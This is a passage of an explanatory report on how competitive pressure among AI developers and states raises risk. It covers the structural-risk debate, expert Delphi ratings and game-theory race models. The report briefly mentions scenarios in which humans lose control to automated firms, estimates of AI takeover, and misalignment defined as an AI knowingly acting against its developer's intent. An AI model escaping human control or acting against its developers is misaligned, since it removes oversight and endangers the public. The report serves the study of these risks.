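# Pressure on decision-makers as a cause of risk from AI

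## What it means to say that pressure causes risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do harm because someone uses it to do harm, or because a system fails in a way its makers did not intend. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies steer the technology, add a further cause, the circumstances of the people who make the decisions. A manager who knows that a safety test should run for another month may still cut it short if a rival is about to release a product, the investors' money is running out or a government customer insists on a date. Pressure here means any feature of a decision-maker's situation that would leave them worse off for making the careful choice, whatever their character or skill. Engineers, company boards, ministers and generals all face it. Much of the literature concerns frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, such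 as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Misuse, accident and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gave the idea that pressure causes risk the form most later writers use. At the time, people working on AI policy commonly divided risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly by people with malicious aims, such as a fraudster who sends faked recordings or an attacker who turns a drone into a bomb. Accidents happen when a system behaves in unintended ways, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes.

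Zwetsloot and Dafoe found both categories useful but thought that together they missed a great deal. Each directs attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the tool or the system that failed. The remedies that come to mind therefore address that step too, such as ethical guidelines, punishment of the culprit, or a more patient or competent engineer. Often the chain is much longer, and someone could have intervened earlier. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means looking for causes of harm in incentives and surroundings as well as in the last person or system to act. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to find out why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

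One question is how AI changes the incentives that people face, and in particular whether it could push even "well-intentioned and competent" decision-makers into costly or risky choices. For example, if AI strengthens attack more than defence in computer networks, a state that does not want conflict has more reason to break into a rival's systems in advance and to escalate quickly in a crisis. Some analysts fear something similar for nuclear forces. These pressures can arise without any AI system malfunctioning or anyone misusing one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also include the erosion of privacy in this category, since AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell.

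The other is how existing incentives shape what people do with AI. In a safety-performance tradeoff, more safety means less speed, capability or profit. An externality is harm that a decision causes to people other than the decision-maker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that people use to make intimate images of others without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't counted in what the company spent on its product. A company has even less reason to pay for preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When a tradeoff and an externality occur together, a company has to give up speed, capability or profit to prevent harm to other people, which is difficult even for a company that means well.

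A race makes a decision-maker's position worse than ordinary competition does. The word is best kept for a contest in which finishing first brings a much larger reward than finishing second, though many authors use it loosely for any hurried competition. Two bakeries on one street compete, but they are not in a race, because the slower one still sells bread. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly close to a winner-take-all contest, in which a developer that spends a few extra months on testing could lose most of the prize. How closely the AI industry fits that description is an empirical question.

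### Shortcuts and costly choices

Pressure can lead to two kinds of bad decision. One is a shortcut, which saves time or money now by accepting more risk. For example, before a fatal crash in 2018, Uber's engineers switched off an emergency brake in their self-driving car because they feared it would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles. The other is a decision to commit large resources or escalate a conflict because holding back looks worse.

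Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War as an example of a harmful choice made under pressure. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to the war even though they worked as designed. Their schedules interlocked, so a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and a government that feared attack could hardly risk waiting. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the example is still useful because, in this account, governments made ruinous decisions for largely defensive reasons.

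What a better decision-maker would have done depends on whether the choice was a shortcut or one with drawbacks that were clear from the start. A shortcut gives up a margin of safety but may do no harm, since many of the tests that people skip would have found nothing. More caution is an obvious improvement there. When the drawbacks are clear from the start, caution may be the reason for accepting them. A prudent general, afraid of being caught unprepared, might mobilise sooner than a reckless one. One kind of choice can also lead to the other. A company that borrows heavily to buy computing power because its rivals have done so accepts a clear drawback, and may later be tempted to take shortcuts because of the debt.

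### The replacement test

We can find out how much of a risk comes from pressure by imagining a more careful or more skilled decision-maker in the same situation and asking how much the risk would fall.

In a hypothetical example, the careless head of an AI company has a 10% chance of releasing a model with a serious fault. A careful successor would have a 2% chance if she were free to act as she thought right. But she faces the same investors, rivals and deadlines, so her chance is 7%. Replacing the head lowers the risk by three percentage points instead of the eight that the successor's character alone would suggest, and pressure accounts for the other five.

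The claim that pressure causes risk has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, replacing the decision-maker does not reduce the risk at all, and the successor ends up at about 10% like her predecessor. In the weak version, the risk falls, but by less than one would expect from the change of person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe sometimes come close to the strong version. They say the structural perspective starts from the assumption that, in many situations, a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically as it was. They do not present this as a finding or apply it to all situations. They also concede that more or better engineers might have helped in the Uber case, which fits the weak version better.

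The strong claim could be true in two ways. The replacement may make the same choice as her predecessor, because with any other choice she would lose her job or the company would lose its business. Or she may choose carefully, but someone else may do the dangerous thing. The avalanche is an example of the second. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone point out in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that many people might set it off, so preventing it would require stopping all of them. We therefore need to specify whether we are measuring the risk from one company or from all companies, because a careful company may make its own product much safer while barely changing the chance that some company causes a disaster.

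Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes this second route more generally. He defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person is distracted, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up, and a different person may lead at each corner. For AI, he tells several versions of a story in which firms hand over more and more of their work to machines until humans have lost control. Managers' jobs go first in one version and engineers' in another, but the ending is the same because firms that automate less fall behind in every version. These scenarios are invented, so they show that the strong claim is coherent but are not evidence that it is true. Critch considers work on the individual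 agents and work on the competitive process complementary, and arguably both necessary.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), including Dafoe, have since used something like the strong claim to define a category of AI risk. Their paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sets out how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. It lists four areas of risk: misuse; misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent; mistakes; and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that would not have been prevented "simply by changing one person's behaviour", or by changing one system's alignment or safety controls. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of the paper's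 scope, arguing that a developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions.

The strong claim goes too far as a general rule about competition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could bring down civilisation, accepts that competitors may each act reasonably and still produce a less safe result together. But it adds that competition does not always reduce safety, because legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can counteract that effect. On this analysis, competition often works through other mechanisms and seldom creates risk by itself, so the effect of competition has to be established for each setting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly lists competitive pressure among its "risk amplifiers". If pressure amplifies carelessness, reducing carelessness should help. The weak claim is therefore the sensible default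 unless the strong one is shown to hold in a particular case.

### The dispute over the category

Clarke and Whittlestone wrote their clarifications because they had noticed people using "structural risk" for different ideas. They read Zwetsloot and Dafoe as treating structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate category of risks. For instance, scientists who want a reputation have reason to publish language models that other people then use to spread misinformation, which is misuse with a structural cause. So it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) is structural. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures.

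Clarke later became more sceptical of the vocabulary, writing in a comment under the post that it mostly introduces confusing abstraction. The simpler point Clarke thought worth keeping is that things can go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often because of a complicated mixture of them. One could call a failure structural if it is mostly due to incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means. The replacement test avoids some of this difficulty because it gives an amount rather than a label. But the causes in a mixture interact, so the shares assigned to character and to situation need not add up to the whole.

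A sharper attack came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and widely read research agenda, had used "accidents" for unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine-learning systems, for example when their designers specify the wrong objective. Krueger thought the distinction between accidents and misuse was a useful simplification there but harmful as a general scheme. To him, "misuse" suggests a supervillain and "accident" suggests an effect that nobody could have predicted, when it is more likely that people did not take a painfully obvious risk seriously enough. He argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. Without regulation,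 he expects AI, like any such technology, to be deployed negligently, with no proper accounting for externalities. He also holds that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, which is the sort of claim about proportions that Clarke and Whittlestone had ruled out, though he recommends their post as a primer.

To Rohin Shah, the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, the words suggested almost the opposite. He replied that when people talk about a product on the market, "accident" tends to assign blame. For example, they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. "Structural" sounds more as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought structural risk was often the better description of reality. He remained worried that people would conclude that developers need only be more careful, when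 incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, wanted to keep "accident" for any case in which an AI system does what its designers never wanted, however negligent they had been. He noted that the official inquiry into Three Mile Island had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame.

Much of this disagreement is about connotation, and the law has more precise terms. One commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post pointed out several steps between intending a harm and causing it by pure accident: knowing that it will be a side effect, knowing that it might happen (recklessness), and failing to recognize a risk that one should have recognized (negligence). Most shortcuts under pressure probably belong on those middle steps. The rest of the dispute is practical. An engineer who knowingly disables a safeguard may be reckless and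 deserve blame, but the next engineer in the same job may do the same, so finding the first one guilty doesn't settle whether dismissing him will make the product safer.

### How experts rate competitive pressure

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. One was "competitive dynamics", meaning competition between developers or states in an AI "race" that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the panel's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.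 Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, experts gave competitive dynamics a mean severity rating of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). The estimate comes from only the 68 panellists who had listed competitive dynamics among their fields. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their peers do, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters would. The definition of competitive dynamics also includes the claim that competition makes unsafe releases more likely, so the panel judged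 how bad the consequences would be without testing that claim.

When all the experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics were not among the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%. Perhaps people find a weapon easier to picture than an incentive, or count competition as a cause of other harms. One panellist raised the severity score on reflection, because so many of the worst scenarios could be traced to cut corners and pressure to deploy.

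The experts also rated each risk assuming that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points to 7%, one of the largest falls in the study. Saeri and colleagues cannot tell whether the experts thought this risk was unusually easy to reduce or whether its high starting estimate left more room to fall. They also deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, so each expert may have imagined different ones. One expert thought that a little coordination between developers would do a lot to ease the race, but was less certain about rivalry between countries.

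## How a race rewards the less careful developer

Developers can gain more from speed than from caution even when they fear a disaster and correctly judge how bad it would be. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows how. Its models leave out most of what happens in a real industry, and their numbers are illustrative. But every assumption is explicit, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can see what to dispute.

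### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a single prize worth 100, and each chooses to be either careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one wins 90% of the time. Each fast developer also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster. In a disaster, each developer loses an amount L, whoever caused it. Let L be 200 for now.

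If both are careful, there is no disaster and each expects half the prize, or 50. If one switches to speed, its expected winnings rise to 90, but there is now a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 200. That expected loss of 20 leaves the faster developer with 70. Its careful rival expects winnings of 10 and the same loss of 20, for a total of -10. If both are fast, each again has an even chance of the prize, but the chance of disaster rises to 20%, so each expects 50 minus 40, or 10. In the table, the developer's own payoff comes first and the rival's second.

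| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 50, 50 | -10, 70 |
| **Developer is fast** | 70, -10 | 10, 10 |

If a developer expects its rival to be careful, it gets 70 by being fast and 50 by being careful. If it expects the rival to be fast, it gets 10 by being fast and -10 by being careful. Being fast is better either way, so the developer doesn't need to guess what the rival will do. The rival reasons the same way, so both get 10, when they could have had 50 each by being careful.

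The missing 80 is all expected damage from the disaster. In this example, speeding up raises one developer's chance of winning only by lowering the other's, and it doesn't make the prize any larger. When both speed up, their chances of winning end up unchanged, but the danger is greater.

Being fast always raises a developer's expected winnings by 40, from 50 to 90 against a careful rival and from 10 to 50 against a fast one. But the added danger lowers its expected payoff by 10% of L, the loss from a disaster. Being fast is therefore the better choice if 0.1 × L is less than 40, or L is less than 400. Above 400, being careful is better whatever the rival does. If L is 500, for instance, a developer that abandons mutual care gets 90 minus 50, or 40, instead of 50.

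A developer must stand to lose four times the entire prize in the disaster before self-interest alone makes it careful. With any smaller loss above zero, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but neither has a reason to be.

### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

There are more than two real developers, and each can give up a little safety or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race between any number of teams, n, to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c minus s, builds the AI first.

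Once a team wins the race, only its own precautions matter. Its level of precaution, s, is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. The maximum capability a team can have, μ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that skimping on safety gains them little. When μ is close to zero, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

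A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 - e, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model is easiest to solve when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the actual state of AI research, because organisations know their resources but not how hard the problem is. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Since the n teams are all in the same position, suppose they all choose the same safety level s, so that each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

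- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s, because the AI works with probability s, while losing to an equally safe team gives it s(1 - e). The difference is se, so the team gains ε × se/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. This costs it ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

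s = μ/(en).

If μ is larger than en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 - μ/(en). With two teams (n = 2), maximum enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 if everyone had chosen complete safety. This is the two-developer example with a continuous range of safety levels instead of two speeds.

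The derivation also shows why adding teams makes disaster more likely. The gain from cutting safety is the same however many teams there are, but the downside shrinks as teams are added, because a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway and so seldom bears the risk it has taken. The chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. Greater enmity increases the gain from cutting safety, because it makes beating the other teams more valuable.

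A less intuitive result of the model is that safety also depends on what teams know about each other's capability. If each team knows only its own, weak teams know that they can win only by taking risks, and they cut safety most. If every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader's safety is s, the runner-up can overtake only by reducing its own safety to s - Δ, and winning would then be worth s - Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 - e), so overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that still deters the runner-up, which is very low if the margin is narrow.

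The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and greater enmity never lowers it. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ, the importance of capability, at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to come first among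 five than among two.

The percentages depend partly on the chosen scale, on which a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. The result about information concerns only knowledge of how capable rivals are. It does not imply that developers would take more risks if they could check one another's safety precautions, a distinction that is important later in this report.

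### The assumptions behind the result

Both models assume that there is one large prize, that safety work slows development, and that the winner would not bear all the harm from a disaster. Changing any of these assumptions can make being careful the better choice.

If the loser gets something too, winning matters less. Suppose the winner in the two-developer example gets 70 and the loser 30. A developer that goes fast against a careful rival then expects 66 in winnings minus 20 for the danger, or 46. It would have expected 50 by staying careful. With L at 200, going fast is better for a developer only if the winner gets over 50 more than the loser.

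Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first developer to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain as much over its competitors as advocates of racing believe. The advocates expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. But that may require being far ahead, and a large lead is hard to keep when competitors can train their systems on the leader's outputs, steal the model or sabotage the leader's data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether AI that improves itself could still produce such a lead. How much the winner would gain is therefore disputed, but a developer's choice depends on how much it expects to gain.

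The advantage of being fast matters just as much. With L at 200 and the whole prize going to the winner, a fast developer has to beat a careful one more than 70% of the time for speed to be worth the risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, assume that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. That is plausible for a test that delays a release by a month, but haste can also slow a developer down. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, note that hurried development might cause small accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress. If being careful doesn't slow a developer down at all, the temptation to neglect safety disappears. In the Oxford model a higher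 μ has a similar effect, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

Who pays for a disaster affects the choice between care and speed, because a fast developer counts only its own expected loss of 20. It imposes another 20 on its rival, and perhaps far more on people outside the race. If it had to compensate the rival, switching from care to speed would leave it with 90 minus 40, or 50, the same as before. Any further charge for harm to the public would make care the better choice. In practice, a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the victims bear the rest of the loss.

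A developer that causes a disaster may well suffer as much as anyone and still bear only part of the total harm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that both lose all future profits if disaster strikes. Even under this assumption, racing can be the only equilibrium when the risk is low. They add that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also took society's losses into account.

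### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

With L at 200, the two-developer example is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent. A contest is a prisoner's dilemma only if it meets both conditions. In the game that players faced in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earned more points in every round whatever the opponent did. But two unsafe players earned 2 points each per round, and two safe players earned only 1 each. Leaving aside the risk of a setback at the end, both players did better when both were unsafe, which game theorists call a deadlock.

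In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can bring down a stag if they work together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. Each therefore does best by making the same choice as the other. This gives two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one in which they hunt the stag.

A small change to the two-developer example turns it into a stag hunt. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% whether one developer is fast or both are. Let L be 500, so the expected loss is 50.

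| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 50, 50 | -40, 40 |
| **Developer is fast** | 40, -40 | 0, 0 |

If the rival is careful, a developer now does better by being careful too, with a payoff of 50 rather than 40. But if the rival is fast, the developer still does better by being fast, with a payoff of 0 rather than -40, because the danger then exists whatever the developer does, and holding back only gives away the prize.

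Abraham and colleagues make this assumption about danger in their model of two countries that want to build AGI. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a probability x of being first. The contest is a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than (0.5 - x)(A - B), and a stag hunt if c is greater. If x is 0.1 and A exceeds B by 100, the threshold is an expected cost of 40, which at a 10% chance of disaster again corresponds to a loss of 400.

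In the original example, where each fast developer adds the same 10 points of danger, the contest is never a stag hunt, because care becomes the better reply to both choices as soon as L passes 400. The outcome lies in between if each fast developer has its own independent 10% chance of causing the disaster. The combined chance is then 19% instead of 20%, because both may fail at once, and the contest is a stag hunt for values of L between 400 and about 444. Whether the contest can be a stag hunt depends on how much danger a developer adds when its rival is already being reckless.

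### Which game describes AI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present advocates' view of a race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. After arguing that racing greatly raises the risk of catastrophe, they reduce the payoff from a mutual race to 1. Racing is still the better choice whether the other side holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). To escape the dilemma, the payoff from racing alone has to fall below the payoff from mutual restraint, so a side must believe that even a race it wins could end badly for it.

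In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) think this holds for superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities. They call the race a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt, because they think it is so dangerous that each side would prefer not to race if the other refrained. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how great the danger must be for that. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from a disaster and q the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds it alone expects (1 - q)W - qD, which is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D). So q must exceed 50% if D equals W, but only 10% if D is nine times W. This threshold leaves out the harm of losing to the rival because it assumes the rival doesn't build. That harm does make building more attractive to a side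 that expects its rival to build.

The essay points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement should be possible by the developers' own estimates. The weak point in this argument is the ratio of nine. One commenter objected that superintelligence might let the person deciding live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which could make winning very valuable to them personally. Decision-makers act on the stakes as they see them, and those may differ a good deal from the stakes for humanity.

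The essay also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Its author accepts in a reply under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* that if a loser's AI can cause one too, mutual restraint can become the only equilibrium at high levels of risk. This matches the two-developer example, in which each fast developer adds its own danger and care is always the better choice once L exceeds 400. Fudenberg and Koh's more complex model also has a middle range of risk in which both racing and restraint are equilibria, and above that range only restraint is. None of these models shows which range the AI industry is in, since that depends on probabilities and losses that nobody has measured.

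### Assurance between rivals

In a prisoner's dilemma, trust between developers is not enough to make them careful, so something has to change the payoffs. In the example, a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gets 70 by being fast and 50 by being careful. A penalty of more than 20 for every fast developer would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors caught only half of the fast developers, the penalty would have to be more than 40.

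In a stag hunt, a developer can have reason to be careful even without a penalty for carelessness, if it is confident enough that its rival will be careful too. When a second fast developer adds no danger, care is the better choice if that confidence exceeds 400/L. The threshold is 80% when L is 500 and 50% when L is 800. A worse disaster lowers the confidence each side needs, but when L is below 400, no level of confidence is enough.

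In a stag hunt, inspection can be enough to sustain an agreement between rivals, because neither side has a reason to cheat once it is sure the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still gain by cheating, so the agreement also needs a way to punish it.

Each side also needs to know how the other judges the danger. Suppose one developer puts its loss from a disaster at 500 and the other puts its own at 200. The second will be fast whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will be fast too, because that is the better response to a fast competitor. A developer that dismisses the danger can therefore lead one that takes it seriously to abandon caution. This is why Abraham and colleagues want the United States and China to have a shared assessment of the risks as well as ways to verify each other's commitments.

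Repeated dealings can make up for some of the missing trust, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI, and that respond to any cheating by accelerating permanently. Suppose the stakes are those of the first example, a disaster would mean a loss of 200, and the risk of disaster is 10% whether one side is fast or both are. Suppose also that payoffs in the rounds before AGI don't depend on what the countries do. A country that cheats gains its advantage of 40 only if AGI arrives in that round, because its rival is fast too from then on. It faces the expected loss of 20 whenever AGI arrives. Restraint is therefore stable if the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below one half. The threat of acceleration stops working when both sides think AGI is close, and it never works if the cheating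 goes unnoticed.

A mistaken belief can also start a race. In a stag hunt, a country that wrongly thinks its rival is racing has good reason to race, and the rival then has good reason to follow. Rendall and colleagues see this danger between the United States and China. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the idea that a race is under way becomes widely accepted.

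## What makes the pressure of a race stronger or weaker

How strongly a race rewards carelessness depends on how many rivals there are, how far apart they are in the race, how much speed they must give up to be safe, and what they know about one another. Economists and political scientists have varied all four conditions in their models. Their results sometimes conflict, usually because developers have different options in different models.

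### The number of rivals

In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, more teams usually mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), which models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting them into safety makes AGI less likely to end in disaster but delays its arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it comes.

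A simple example, made up for this report, shows how splitting an industry among more firms can strengthen the pressure to cut safety work. Suppose the industry has 120 engineers, half working on speed and half on safety, and a firm's chance of being first equals its share of all the speed engineers. A single firm with all 120 is certain to be first however it uses them. If there are two firms of 60 and one moves 10 of its 30 safety engineers to speed, its chance rises from 50% to 57%, an increase of a seventh. If there are four firms of 30 and one moves five of its 15 safety engineers, its chance rises from 25% to 31%, an increase of nearly a quarter. Both firms give up a third of their safety work, but the one with more rivals gains proportionally more because its extra engineers increase the industry's total number of speed engineers by a smaller percentage.

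Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

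Suppose winning is worth 100, a disaster is worth -200 to every firm, and AGI has a 40% chance of ending in disaster. The winner's expected payoff is 60 minus 80, or -20. The expected payoff for a firm that stays out while others build is -80. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the winner.

The effect of extra resources on safety depends on the same critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms can do more safety work alongside their work on capability. In a crowded market, it makes disaster more likely. Restricting computing power could therefore reduce the risk of disaster in a crowded market but increase it in a market with few firms.

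A firm in such a race can sometimes gain by promising to go slowly. In the model, if the promise is credible, competitors slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The engineer example suggests when to expect this. If two firms have 30 speed engineers each, one more engineer adds 0.82 percentage points to a firm's chance of winning. If its rival cuts its speed team to 20, another engineer adds only 0.78 points. The rival's cut also makes the firm more likely to win, so the firm's own carelessness is more likely to matter.

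When a firm that is far ahead promises to slow down, its rival can have more reason to hurry rather than less, because the rival has a better chance of catching up. If the leader has 60 engineers working on speed and the laggard has 20, one more engineer adds 0.93 percentage points to the laggard's chance of winning. If the leader cuts its team to 40, one more engineer adds 1.09 points. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that each company races harder when there are more companies, but that when one holds back, its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

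### The distance between rivals

In the Oxford model, a close race is the most dangerous kind, at least when every team knows every team's capability. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on races between states, finds that a race with a clear leader can be more dangerous than a tie.

In their model, two states compete to be first to use a new technology successfully, which brings a strategic advantage. Both may learn more about the technology in each period. A state can wait, or it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. Once it has learned enough, it can instead choose a weaker version it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe and certain to work. Enmity again measures how bad it is to lose, but here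 losing is never as bad as a disaster.

In one illustration, a state that works at the limit of its knowledge has an 11% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, while a state that stays one step below its limit has a 1% chance. The laggard can build only one version, which is at its limit. If it catches up with the leader, it can use an equally powerful version with a 1% chance of disaster.

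Catching up can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the laggard would have done while behind. If enmity is high and even the laggard's crude version of the technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard gambles by using it, so catching up reduces the danger. If enmity is moderate or the crude version seldom works, the laggard waits. Catching up then increases the danger, because the laggard becomes willing to use the technology.

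Stafford and colleagues compare the pressure in an AI race to that at the end of a running race. Runners who are level can win without cheating, and those far behind have given up. The runner most tempted to take a shortcut across the field is a little way back. A laggard in that position also makes the leader less careful, because the leader can win first and so prevent the laggard from causing a disaster.

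In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is level with its rival can hold back in the hope of winning later with a safe version. Teams in Armstrong's Oxford model choose their precautions only once, so a team that is level with another can pull ahead only by dropping some. Stafford and colleagues suspect that the hope of winning later weakens as more competitors join. In both models, more enmity never makes the race safer.

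The distance between competitors also affects who would agree to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states pursuing superintelligence, assuming a 15% risk of catastrophe. It calculates how bad a loss of control must be before each state prefers a mutual pause to racing. In one range of severity, the frontrunner would choose a pause, but the laggard would still rather race to close the gap. A pause that freezes the current ranking is worse for the laggard than for the frontrunner, so the laggard may not accept an offer that seems fair to the frontrunner.

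### How much speed safety costs

The pressure is stronger when a developer must give up more speed to be safe, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows. Fudenberg and Koh imagine two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

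Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's development at full speed lowers them at a rate of 30% a year. Suppose also that the fastest safe speed is half of full speed.

- If a firm slows to the safe speed alone, it gives up half of its own growth, or 25 percentage points a year.
- If both firms slow down, each gives up the same 25 points but avoids half of the damage from its rival, or 15 points. The net cost is 10 points a year.

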